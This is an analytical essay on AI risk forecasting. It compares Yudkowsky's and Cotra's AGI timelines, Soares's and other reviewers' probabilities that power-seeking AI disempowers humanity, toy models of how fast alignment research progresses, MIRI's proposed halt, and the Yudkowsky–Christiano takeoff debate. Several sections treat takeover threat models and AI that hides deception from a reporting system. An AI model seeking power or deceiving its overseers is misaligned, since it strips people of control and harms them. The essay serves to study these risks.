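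A later forecaster tried to fix the method by counting the computation that evolution had used to produce brains, and estimated about 10⁴³ operations. Yudkowsky says he could tell at the time that this was far too high, because it assumed that people would never find a better way to design a mind than repeating evolution. He accuses Cotra of making the same mistake with newer technology. Her calculation starts from gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a network in small steps to reduce its errors. He expected researchers to find a method that needed less computation well before 2050.

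Cotra had allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computation needed for a fixed task would halve every two or three years. Yudkowsky thought this assumption had absurd implications for the past. It implied that someone using only techniques from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computation, and that someone using the techniques of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo.

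Yudkowsky also invoked Platt's law, an old joke that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, which is about where Cotra's median was. He calls her report "Very Serious" throughout the dialogue, so he may well be alluding to it when he mentions "very serious people" and their thirty years in his April 2022 post.

Yudkowsky partly accepts one objection from his imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy, who asks how he can know that 2050 is too late an estimate if biology is no guide to the date. He replies that biological estimates are very weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, and that, separately, his own quite different model implies that Cotra's dates "happen to be too long". Most of the essay supports only the first claim. For the second, he argues more briefly that knowledge accumulates, that researchers look for the easiest route, and that three decades is long enough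 for big changes of method.

### Why he gave no year

Yudkowsky wrote that he had not tried to produce a median year for AGI. He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. He also thought AGI timelines were bad for people's mental health. But he admitted that he behaved like someone whose median fell "well before 2050".

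He mentioned an earlier year only in passing, as a tentative, conditional guess. If developers were still using gradient descent when the world ended, he wrote, the end must have come before anyone found a better method, so the world "probably ended before say 2040(???)". Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, read the dialogue as implying a median between 2025 and 2040.

Yudkowsky also had a more principled reason. He thought people could predict that AGI would arrive but not when, just as someone in early 2019 could have expected a pandemic eventually without being able to say that one would start that November. People close to an invention often think it is fifty years away when it is only two years away. He advised anyone without special knowledge to plan on at most two years' warning.

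In practice, following this advice is close to having a short timeline. A planner who believes AGI will come in 2045 can spend a decade on basic research, but one who believes it could come at any time, with two years' notice, can't count on having that decade. Yudkowsky could therefore treat the situation as urgent without claiming to know when AGI would arrive.

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive should make people less confident that it is far away as well as less confident that it is near. Yudkowsky has an irritating character called Humbali argue that a very uncertain forecaster should move toward later dates, because a wider spread of possible years looks more modest. Yudkowsky's extreme counterexample is a forecast with a median 50,000 years away. It is spread very widely, but it also implies near-certainty that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years, which no one would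 call modest.

### What Open Philanthropy replied

Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* had already defended the method as a way to set limits, though he accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had pointed out to him. He replied directly to Yudkowsky on December 23, 2021. According to MIRI's summary, he mainly argued that Cotra's figure is a soft upper bound, that it doesn't depend on current methods leading to AGI, and that Moravec's forecast looks good in hindsight.

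Cotra wrote in her report that once people could afford to build transformative AI by one expensive route, somebody would probably do it by that route or a cheaper one. On its own, this would make her dates too late, as Yudkowsky said. But she also allowed for obstacles that could cause delays, such as a shortage of suitable training data, and she treated her result as a central estimate after weighing both.

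Karnofsky thought Moravec had done well for someone forecasting a technology decades ahead with no plan for building it. He thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 would look impressive if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2040. In response to the comparison with watts, he said he would have taken a forecast based on power seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, and had begun to match insects when it used as much power as an insect. He thought computation did have this kind of relationship with ability.

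The underlying factual disagreement was about whether the existing approach would work. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly similar to GPT-3, given enough computation and a few more decades of work, would probably be enough for transformative AI. If Karnofsky was right, Cotra's calculation did put a rough limit on how late AGI could arrive.

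### Unusually short, or unusually vague?

| Forecaster | When | Chance by the early or mid-2030s | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI research staff | 2017 | "Medium-to-high" chance of no AGI by 2035 | None given |
| Cotra | 2020 | 10% by 2031 | 2052 |
| Yudkowsky | December 2021 | None given | "Well before 2050" |
| Cotra | August 2022 | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 | 2040 |

MIRI's leaders expected AGI sooner than Open Philanthropy's did. Karnofsky's median at the end of 2021 was around 2060. MIRI recommended Soares's comments on Carlsmith's report as a good summary of its leaders' views. In those comments, Soares had put the probability of advanced AI by 2070 at 85 percent, higher than the figure Cotra gave for the whole century.

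But they weren't far outside the range of opinion among people who studied the question, so Yudkowsky's median date doesn't explain what set him apart in 2022. Karnofsky knew several people who had read Cotra's analysis and come away with medians of fifteen years or less, which would mean the mid-2030s at the latest. Cotra herself soon moved a long way in their direction. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported the change four months after Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post, and her new median would also count as "well before 2050".

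Yudkowsky's vagueness was more unusual. Cotra published probabilities for particular years, so people can score her forecasts. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gave a 40 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 would outscore Cotra, who gave 10 percent, by two bits if it arrived by then, and score about 0.6 bits worse than her if it didn't. Nobody can score Yudkowsky's "well before 2050" this way. It would have been right if AGI had arrived in 2023, and it could still be right if AGI arrives in 2040.

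### How the dates look in 2026

Alexander returned to the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), comparing Cotra's assumptions with later measurements by Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. She had been close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. Her big error was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when Epoch's figure is 3 times. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she had effective computation growing by a factor of 3.6 a year instead of 10.7. At the faster rate, the wait in the trillion-fold example above falls from 22 years to about 12, and the date moves from 2042 to 2032.

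Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers couldn't work on that goal directly. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her adjustment made the error worse, but even the study's own rate, only about 1.7 times a year, was too low. Progress on an image-recognition task that researchers had already worked on extensively was a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

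In 2023, Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model that included the effect of AI speeding up AI research. This addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox graded Davidson's model in 2025, and when he put Epoch's figures into it, the result was 2030.

Yudkowsky has since called his critique clearly correct. He was right that 2050 deserved much less weight than Open Philanthropy gave it, and his test about GPT-2 and Go was aimed at the assumption that failed. But he used that failure as a reason to reject the whole model, saying that no one could repair it, when correcting a single growth rate would have brought it very close to the dates forecasters give today. The corrected model's agreement with other current forecasts is also limited evidence, since nobody can check its predictions until AGI arrives.

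Alexander also finds that the change of method Yudkowsky expected has not happened. Developers have mostly kept improving their models by scaling up the approach they were already using. The largest departure came around 2024, when they began letting models do much more computation before answering, but Alexander doesn't think this was the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. He still credits Yudkowsky for arguing that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because somebody found a better method. So far Yudkowsky looks closer to right about when AGI will arrive, though Karnofsky looks closer about how developers will reach it.

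Alexander says current estimates of when AGI will arrive range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates coming mainly from people who expect today's methods to fail. This range is his impression of the debate, not a poll result, and it may leave out many people who expect AGI later. The AI Futures Project, which regularly revises its forecasts, wrote in mid-2026 that its timelines had become slightly shorter and that it was somewhat more confident in them. One milestone it forecasts is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

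Like Cotra, the AI Futures Project estimates how much effective computation such a milestone requires, but it bases the estimate on the length of the coding tasks that existing AI systems can complete. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, since the estimate starts from the behavior of actual AI systems instead of the human brain. Forecasters had no such measurements in 1988 and few in 2020.

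## Would more time have raised their estimate of survival?

Yudkowsky and Soares didn't need to name a year to argue that powerful AI is hard to align. Carlsmith made a milder case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and he wrote that its main arguments don't need dangerous systems to arrive in any particular period. He chose 2070 as a cutoff so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. But the probability someone draws from such arguments can depend heavily on dates. Soares's reply to Carlsmith's report is the best evidence of how much his own estimate did, because it gives separate probabilities for dangerous AI arriving by 2070 and for what would happen if it did.

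### What Soares's 77 percent contains

Carlsmith divided the danger into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The first is that by 2070 it becomes feasible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at powerful tasks such as research or strategy, makes plans, and understands what it could gain by taking power. The second is that people have strong incentives to build it. The third is that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look good enough to deploy. The fourth is that some of the deployed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking grows until humanity has permanently lost control, and the sixth is that the loss is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying his probabilities gave about a 5 percent chance that all six hold, which he raised to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

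In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares used a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. He gave an 85 percent chance that the AI would become feasible by 2070. If it did, he gave a 95 percent chance that alignment would be hard in Carlsmith's sense, and if both were true, a 95 percent chance that deployed systems would disempower humanity. Multiplying these gives a 77 percent chance that all three premises are true.

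The other 23 percent consists of a 15 percent chance that no such AI becomes feasible by 2070 and about an 8 percent chance that it does and humanity survives anyway. This fits Soares's remark that most of the survival probability came from "we have more time than I expect".

If he had thought the AI only 50 percent likely by 2070, his estimate of the risk of catastrophe by that date would have fallen from 77 to about 45 percent. His two 95 percent estimates would be unchanged, so the risk *given* such AI by 2070 would still be about 90 percent. The near-zero estimate of survival was about what happens once AGI exists, so on this arithmetic a later timeline would not raise it and would only move some of the danger past 2070.

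The arithmetic holds the 90 percent fixed, though, which assumes that more time would not change it. Carlsmith asked Soares how his numbers would change if AGI arrived after 2070. According to Bensinger's summary of the reply, Soares would give humanity much better odds in that case.

Soares didn't say how much lower the risk would be after 2070. Suppose it were 90 percent before 2070 and 50 percent after, and AGI were certain to arrive eventually. Soares's 85 percent chance of AGI by 2070 would then imply an overall chance of survival of about 16 percent, while a 50 percent chance of AGI by then would imply about 30 percent. If the risk stayed at 90 percent after 2070, the chance of survival would be about 10 percent on any timeline. Soares's reply rules out that last case, so a later date would have raised his estimate.

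A 10 percent chance of survival given AGI is also higher than most people would call near zero. Soares warned that his figures for catastrophe were quick and probably too low. He suspected himself of the "multi-stage fallacy", in which someone splits a claim into steps, gives each a reasonable-looking probability, and gets a product that is far too small. When he tried Carlsmith's six premises instead of three, his off-the-cuff numbers gave a 69 percent chance of catastrophe overall, or 81 percent given the AI. His considered estimate of survival was therefore lower than either set of figures implies, but he didn't say by how much.

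Soares also wrote out a case for survival as a product of probabilities, to show how the choice of steps affects the answer. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to 22.5 percent. Soares stressed that these weren't his numbers. In this example, a guarantee of 20 years would double the chance of survival to 45 percent, and the other two conditions would still have to hold. Carlsmith objected that humanity has some chance of surviving even if not all three hold. That is surely right, but the example suggests that Soares thought time was necessary, or nearly so, but far from sufficient.

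### Reviewers with the same timeline and opposite conclusions

Open Philanthropy asked about a dozen people to review Carlsmith's report, and most of them gave probabilities for all six premises. The figures below come from *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, except for the last column, which is the third column divided by the second.

| | Such AI feasible by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 | Implied risk given such AI by 2070 |
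|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | Over 77% | Over 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 5% | 8% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | Less than 1 in 3 million |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked on the AI Futures Project's timelines, and David Thorstad, a philosopher, gave almost the same probability that the AI would be feasible by 2070. Their estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of about three million. (Kokotajlo's entries for the separate premises multiply to only 44 percent. He put his real estimate higher because, like Soares, he worried about the multi-stage fallacy.)

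Thorstad's main doubt doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the leading defenses of instrumental convergence, a thesis Yudkowsky had taken for granted. It argues that none of them establishes a version strong enough to support the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity. Someone who accepts this argument should be relaxed even about AGI in 2030, and expecting AGI in 2090 instead wouldn't make anyone who rejects it safe.

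Another philosopher, David Wallace, gave the AI only a 10 percent chance of being feasible by 2070, the lowest figure in the group. He put the risk of catastrophe by then at 2 percent, which was lower than Carlsmith's estimate. But his figures imply a risk of about one in five if the AI does arrive, more than twice Carlsmith's.

If Soares had used Carlsmith's timeline estimate of 65 percent, his estimate of the risk by 2070 would have been 59 percent. Carlsmith's would have been about 7 percent with Soares's 85 percent. Their actual risk estimates differed roughly fifteenfold, and their different timelines directly account for a factor of only 1.3.

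Timelines could still have a larger effect indirectly. Carlsmith pointed out that the difficulty of alignment has no obvious connection with when AGI arrives. People's readiness does, and each reviewer's later premises combine readiness with difficulty. A reviewer who expects AGI in fifteen years and one who expects it in forty-five are therefore judging readiness at different dates, even when they are assessing the same premise.

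### How much research time is worth

A toy model helps here. Nobody at MIRI proposed it, and it is only an illustration. Suppose that in every year before AGI arrives, researchers have the same small chance *h* of solving alignment. The chance that they solve it within *T* years is then

1 − exp(−*hT*)

and the average wait for a solution is 1/*h* years.

| Yearly rate *h* | Average wait | Solved within 10 years | Solved within 50 years |
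|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 100 years | 10% | 39% |
| 2% | 50 years | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 10 years | 63% | Over 99% |

Forty extra years would raise the estimate of survival by four percentage points for someone who believes the slowest rate, and by 45 points for someone who believes the rate is 2 percent. So two people can agree that AGI is ten years away and that this is much too soon, but disagree widely about how much fifty years would help.

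Yudkowsky preferred to count in log odds, and on that scale a long delay helps considerably even at the slowest rate. Going from 10 to 50 years then multiplies the odds of a solution by about five, because the odds are nearly proportional to the time available when *hT* is small. That is a gain of more than two bits of dignity, and the gain is larger at every faster rate. An extreme pessimist should therefore value a long delay highly, even though the probability they would quote afterwards is still tiny.

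Even if researchers solve the problem, the developer that builds AGI still has to recognize the right solution, use it, and have it work on the first critical try. If the chance of all that were 10 percent, then at *h* = 2 percent the chance of survival would rise from about 2 percent with ten years of research to about 6 percent with fifty. Extra time adds little to the chance of survival here, even though research goes fairly well, because people lack the unlimited retries that Yudkowsky attached to his 100 years.

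The lack of a solution to alignment by 2022 is weak evidence about the yearly chance of finding one. MIRI had turned to the problem around 2003. If the chance had been 0.1 percent a year, the probability of no solution after twenty years would have been 98 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would still have been 67 percent, so the failure favors the lower rate by a factor of only 1.5. Even at 10 percent a year, twenty years would have passed without a solution about one time in seven. To be strongly confident in a very low rate, MIRI's leaders needed better evidence, such as a close look at how much partial progress researchers had made.

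### MIRI's evidence that progress was slow

In 2017 MIRI began a new research program to find a practical way to build AI systems that people could understand and align, without relying on gradient descent. Its staff kept most of the work private. At the end of 2019 they reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

A year later Soares wrote, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the program, and others moved to new experiments.

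This was evidence about MIRI's own rate of progress, but it's hard to say what it implied for anyone else's. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the subject was inherently difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong, though he and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory. Only inherent difficulty would suggest that everyone should expect to be slow. If MIRI had done the research badly, another team could go faster, and a wrong theory would count only against MIRI's approach. Outsiders couldn't form their own view because they hadn't seen most of the research.

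One reason Soares gave for losing hope was a sense that MIRI's researchers "were moving too slowly", given how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment was. He wrote that the field was "working under a deadline", and that if a project was too slow, it was better to drop it and look for one with a real chance of mattering. His judgment of the research therefore already depended partly on his timelines. The same research at the same pace might have been worth continuing if AGI had looked a century away, so citing MIRI's failure and its short timelines as two independent reasons for despair would be double counting.

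MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about other groups' work. In July 2022, Soares reviewed about a dozen plans for aligning AI to see whether each addressed what he considered the central problem, the sharp left turn. He thought most of them assumed the problem away or worked on something else. One proposal was to train a second system to report what an AI secretly knows, so that developers could detect deception early. Soares replied that the reporting system would probably stop working just as the AI's abilities improved suddenly and it began to think in unfamiliar concepts. If the reporting system improved suddenly too, developers would face the original problem again, because they would have to keep that system honest.

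He made some exceptions. He thought John Wentworth's research on whether different minds arrive at the same natural concepts would solve a large part of the problem if its main hypothesis were true, though he doubted it was. He strongly supported more work on understanding how neural networks work internally, but expected it to be enough only if it succeeded far beyond its current ambitions. He also thought a few people MIRI supported, including Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, were looking at the right kind of question, but he expected that research like theirs would take a century, at the last decade's rate of progress, to produce an understanding of minds good enough to align them.

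If we treat a century as the average wait, *h* is about 1 percent, which puts Soares in the part of the table where time matters a lot. Ten years of such research would have a 10 percent chance of success, and fifty years would have 39 percent. He also thought that early breakthroughs might lead quickly to others, or that fifty people working this way instead of three to six might find the crucial thread. If the rate rose in proportion to the number of people, a generous assumption, fifty people would have a 56 to 81 percent chance of success within ten years.

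In "A central AI alignment problem" (2022), Soares called it "flatly false" that he thought alignment was extraordinarily hard, and compared it to other scientific fields that people had mastered. He was less hopeful because almost nobody was working on the hard parts, and he didn't expect most researchers to see the need until too late.

If 290 out of 300 researchers are working on the wrong problem, forty more years would mostly produce more work on that problem. Soares applied this reasoning to political agreements between AI developers. He endorsed trying to form an alliance and wrote that it would take "a bunch of the time pressure off", but not enough for him to expect the field to eventually succeed, because so few of its members were working on the central problem. More time would have raised his estimate of survival a good deal if it also gave people a chance to change their minds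 about what to work on, but otherwise only a little.

### The case that progress could be faster

The optimists had two rather different arguments, one about conceptual breakthroughs and the other about experiments.

A commenter under MIRI's 2024 strategy update thought researchers could solve technical alignment, or at least become far less confused about it, within ten years and perhaps much sooner. The commenter estimated that only about ten to twenty people had developed original approaches, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Similarly, physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed a state of absolute rest, until Einstein dropped that assumption. Work that makes this kind of progress looks odd to outsiders until it is published.

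This is a fair reason not to read much into a lack of visible progress, but a weaker reason to expect success in ten years, since Einstein, Newton and Darwin were chosen as examples only because they succeeded. Physicists could also test relativity by observing starlight during an eclipse, and could have tried again if clouds had blocked the view. Someone with a similar insight about superintelligence may have to rely on it before anyone has run a comparable test.

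Carlsmith made the second argument in his replies to Soares. He expected people to spend years working with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to produce useful data, while AI tools gave them steadily more help. He imagined developers trying systems in limited settings, seeing what went wrong and withdrawing them where necessary. On this view, progress is slow while researchers are speculating about machines that don't exist, and speeds up as they get real examples.

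If he's right, the toy model undervalues some years and overvalues others. Twenty extra years before anyone builds a capable language model may be worth less than two extra years afterward. MIRI's record up to 2020 would also be weak evidence about the rate in 2026, because MIRI did most of its work before the informative systems existed, and its main program deliberately avoided the method that produced them.

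*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* combines a low opinion of current research with this kind of optimism. It estimates that there are about 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers and says the field is not on track, because existing techniques rely on human supervision and people won't be able to supervise superhuman systems reliably. But it treats alignment as a solvable machine-learning problem on which researchers can do real science as models improve. On that view, the field mainly lacks effort, which is easier to add than time.

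By 2026 the experimental argument had more evidence to draw on, including the series of GPT models that *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* cites. Those models are evidence that people can keep ordinary AI products reasonably well behaved as those products improve. The two sides dispute whether that is progress on alignment in MIRI's sense.

In 2022 Soares said in advance that some apparent successes wouldn't change his view, such as language models learning to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He expected AIs to improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn without anyone having made progress on the underlying difficulty. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain levels of capability with no sharp left turn. But he couldn't say which levels, and only hoped to recognize them when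 he saw them. He admitted that his model inconveniently left skeptics unconvinced until too late.

Someone who discounts most of the good news available before the dangerous moment will keep a low estimate of *h* whether or not the true rate has risen. MIRI's evidence seems good enough to show that progress was slow on the approaches its own leaders believed in. But it falls far short of establishing a rate of 0.1 percent a year for everyone, and Soares's own figure of a century implies a rate ten times higher.

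### What a halt was supposed to achieve

In a March 2023 article in TIME magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by an international agreement. MIRI made a halt its leading policy aim the same year. In its 2024 update, MIRI said it had become less hopeful about anyone finding technical solutions in time, and more hopeful about the public and governments, who had reacted to warnings about extinction more sensibly than it expected. If governments weren't ready to impose a moratorium, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to do so later.

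Supporting a moratorium is compatible with any value of *h*, including zero. Even somebody who believed that nobody would ever solve alignment would want a halt, because everyone alive would go on living in the meantime. So MIRI's support doesn't prove that it thought time was what humanity lacked.

MIRI was pessimistic that alignment research would "have time to bear fruit" unless policy gave the field more time, which implies that more time would help. A commenter who referred to MIRI as "we" wrote that they would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention without the premise that people won't solve alignment in time. The same commenter gave "we're very likely generations away from solving alignment" as an example of a claim that policymakers would find hard to check. Generations, like Soares's century, is short enough that a fifty-year halt would make a large difference.

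The halt MIRI wanted also had no fixed length. It would last until people's knowledge, and their justified confidence in it, had "drastically changed", and until they could keep the systems away from malicious or careless actors. Most MIRI researchers polled in late 2023 expected AGI within ten years, so the halt could easily last several times longer than they thought humanity had left.

A footnote to the update, however, reports that Soares and Yudkowsky both thought humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by "uploading" minds (running copies of human brains on computers), and then have the smarter humans work out alignment. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope. Soares had touched on enhancement in July 2022, when he wrote that he doubted there was time for "superbabies"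 but that people should go for it.

Soares also had a practical reason. Under a moratorium, officials would eventually have to decide when it was safe to continue, and he didn't trust them to tell a real solution from a bad one. They would find it much easier to judge whether an attempt to enhance human intelligence had worked, and the risks of a mistake would be far lower.

Under this plan, little alignment research would get done in the early decades of a halt, which would instead be used to produce smarter people to do it later. Commenters on the update disagreed about how long that would take. One thought that repeated embryo selection would take decades to generations and that gene editing and uploading wouldn't work within the next few decades. Another replied that scientists already knew of enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Even if that disputed claim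 is true, a ten-year pause would end while the resulting children were still at school.

Suppose that ordinary researchers have roughly a 0.1 percent chance of solving alignment each year and enhanced researchers have roughly a 5 percent chance. A fifty-year halt in which the enhanced researchers work for the last twenty years would then have about a 64 percent chance of success. A thirty-year halt that ends just as they are ready to start would have a 3 percent chance, so it would help very little unless AGI took some time to arrive after the halt ended.

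Any such plan also depends on the halt lasting. Soares noted in 2022 that building an unaligned AGI gets cheaper every year. Suppose researchers have a yearly chance *h* of finding a solution, and the halt has a yearly chance *k* of collapsing, with AGI following immediately. The chance that the solution comes first is then *h*/(*h* + *k*). If *k* is 2 percent, that chance is 5 percent at the slowest research rate, 33 percent at Soares's rate of one solution per century, and 71 percent if *h* is 5 percent.

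No halt can give researchers practice on the real thing before the first critical try, but smarter researchers might also be better at getting a design right without it. This is probably why Soares and Yudkowsky wanted enhancement rather than just a century of ordinary research, although the update doesn't state this explicitly.

The footnote is in slight tension with Soares's earlier statement that humanity's odds would be much better if AGI came after 2070. Perhaps he became more pessimistic about ordinary researchers between 2021 and 2024, as MIRI's general remarks about technical solutions suggest. Or perhaps he had always assumed that fifty extra years would bring a larger and better-directed field, and possibly smarter people. Bensinger's one-line summary of Soares's answer doesn't show which explanation is right, and Yudkowsky gave no answer even that brief on the record in 2022.

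## What did they mean by a fast takeoff, and why did they expect one?

Forecasts of takeoff also cover how much AI will have changed the world before it exceeds the range of human ability. Yudkowsky explained his view most fully in an argument with Christiano, who had explained in "Takeoff Speeds" (February 2018) why he expected a slow takeoff. On September 14, 2021, Yudkowsky responded to the essay section by section in a chat room, and the two argued about it on and off for the next week. Cotra joined the later sessions.

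### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's picture

Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. The four years have to end before the one year begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubled would lie inside a four-year period in which it also doubled.

World output was growing by 3 to 4 percent a year in 2021, which doubles it about every twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 percent. So a "slow" takeoff includes several years of growth far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano expected very powerful AI to cause this growth before anyone had incredibly powerful AI. He thought the world would already be in upheaval when the most dangerous systems appeared.

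Yudkowsky mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead", with the deaths taking three seconds. (Christiano told him growth was actually below 5 percent.) Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had misdescribed the fast view as growth leaping from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent. Yudkowsky himself expected no economy to be left to grow at that rate. He would bet against a four-year doubling only if an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as the first one-year doubling.

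Yudkowsky was much less definite about the period just before the end than about the final three seconds. Cotra recalled that he had allowed for anything from two hours to a couple of years between subhuman and superhuman AI. He said there might or might not be a strange period, perhaps three months or two years long, with "half-genius systems running around". He was confident that such systems wouldn't transform the economy before the end.

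People cared about takeoff speed partly because it affects what preparation is useful. If a single project advances suddenly and alone, much depends on whether its staff have the technical details right, whereas governments have more to do if change comes over several years and through many companies. Scott Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that people who expect a slower takeoff should spend less effort on perfecting technical details in advance and more on being able to steer policy.

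### An older argument with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky had debated a version of this question with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Hanson expected AI to advance through many specialized pieces spread across the economy, with no single project far ahead. Yudkowsky thought one system could improve itself until it outstripped everyone else. Two of his main arguments against Christiano, from human evolution and from feedback loops, go back to that debate.

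He developed both in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), where he asked what return a mind gets from using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. Self-improvement stalls if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, but accelerates if the returns hold up. He used the history of human evolution to argue that the returns could not be very low.

By 2021 Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo and GPT-3 had refuted Hanson, and that events had turned out even more extreme than his own predictions. He read "Takeoff Speeds" as a restatement of Hanson's case. This was somewhat unfair to Christiano, who also expected an explosive transition and thought alignment was frightening however fast takeoff was. Christiano disagreed with him about the years before the explosion.

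### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky inferred from human evolution that some small changes to the design of a mind bring large gains across many subjects at once, and that AI developers could come across such a change. Chimpanzees have, by his rough estimate, at least 95 percent of the brain machinery that humans have, but they have far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. Natural selection produced the difference with fairly few genes. It favored hominids who could chip handaxes and outwit one another, and the resulting brains were also good enough for nuclear physics.

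Christiano answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution didn't select them for usefulness. On the tasks that chimpanzees evolved to do, humans are better by a much smaller margin. A process that steadily improves one trait can cause sudden changes in another that it isn't optimizing, and evolution can start favoring general intelligence quite quickly when an animal's circumstances change. AI developers want useful systems from the outset, so they should get considerable use out of the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee well before they have the equivalent of a human.

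Yudkowsky thought this explained only why the leap might not happen again, not what the curve of AI progress would look like instead. He accused Christiano of treating smoothness as the default and demanding that everyone else disprove it. He argued that people now know a human-like mind is possible and that evolution reached one by a short step. For the economy to double over four years first, he thought, developers would have to find something general enough to do that and then fail for years to find anything that generalizes further.

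Christiano guessed that humans surpass chimpanzees mostly because they have bigger brains with more neurons. Yudkowsky replied that elephants' brains weigh three or four times as much as humans', and that a big brain would have been a proportionally smaller burden for a large dinosaur than for a hominid. He argued that if bigger brains reliably meant more intelligence, some large animal should have evolved high intelligence long before hominids did. He concluded that hominids must have had better "algorithms", which made a bigger brain worth having.

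Christiano pointed out that elephants have far fewer connections between neurons than humans do. He added that brain size had been growing faster and faster in both birds and primates, so whatever made these animals special began long before humans and chimpanzees separated. Yudkowsky didn't dispute that many of the improvements were old. He was most confident that hominids had better algorithms than dinosaurs, and less sure how much had changed after the split from chimpanzees.

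That concession weakens his best example, because the abrupt step is supposed to lie between chimpanzees and humans. If most of the important changes came earlier and the last stretch was largely growth, AI developers might likewise make a few big discoveries while AI is still weak, then spend years scaling it with fairly predictable results. Yudkowsky agreed that intelligence would be less frightening if evolution had simply added more of the same and the results had improved predictably.

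Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, critically examined Christiano's answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. This seems about right, because although human evolution shows that a small change in a mind can have enormous consequences, it's a single case, and the process behind it differed from AI development in the respect Christiano was asking about.

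### The nuclear pile

"Takeoff Speeds" also answers the argument from recursive self-improvement. Christiano wrote that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a small difference in a feedback loop can make the difference between no effect and a huge one, and he compared AI to a nuclear pile.

When an atom in a pile splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. After 10,000 generations, a reaction is about 22,000 times its original size if the factor is 1.001, but only about 0.00005 times its original size if the factor is 0.999. Raising the factor by 0.002 therefore makes the final reaction nearly 500 million times as large. Shortly before the first pile became self-sustaining, in Chicago in 1942 (an hour before, according to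 Yudkowsky), its builders had a pile that could almost sustain a reaction.

The calculation establishes a threshold but not a speed. At a factor of 1.001, the reaction takes 693 generations to double, which is almost two years if a generation lasts a day and under twelve minutes if it lasts a second. The analogy supports a fast takeoff only if we also assume that AI goes through its rounds of self-improvement quickly, or that the factor soon rises well above 1.

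Human researchers complicate the analogy too, because they keep improving AI whether or not AI can improve itself. They are like an outside source feeding neutrons into the pile. If each improvement people make leads to *k* further improvements made by AI, and each of those leads to *k* more, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

for any *k* below 1. Progress would already be twice as fast as people could manage alone at *k* = 0.5, and ten times as fast at *k* = 0.9. So there would be a conspicuous acceleration before the threshold, if people actually used AI in their research and if *k* rose slowly enough for anyone to notice.

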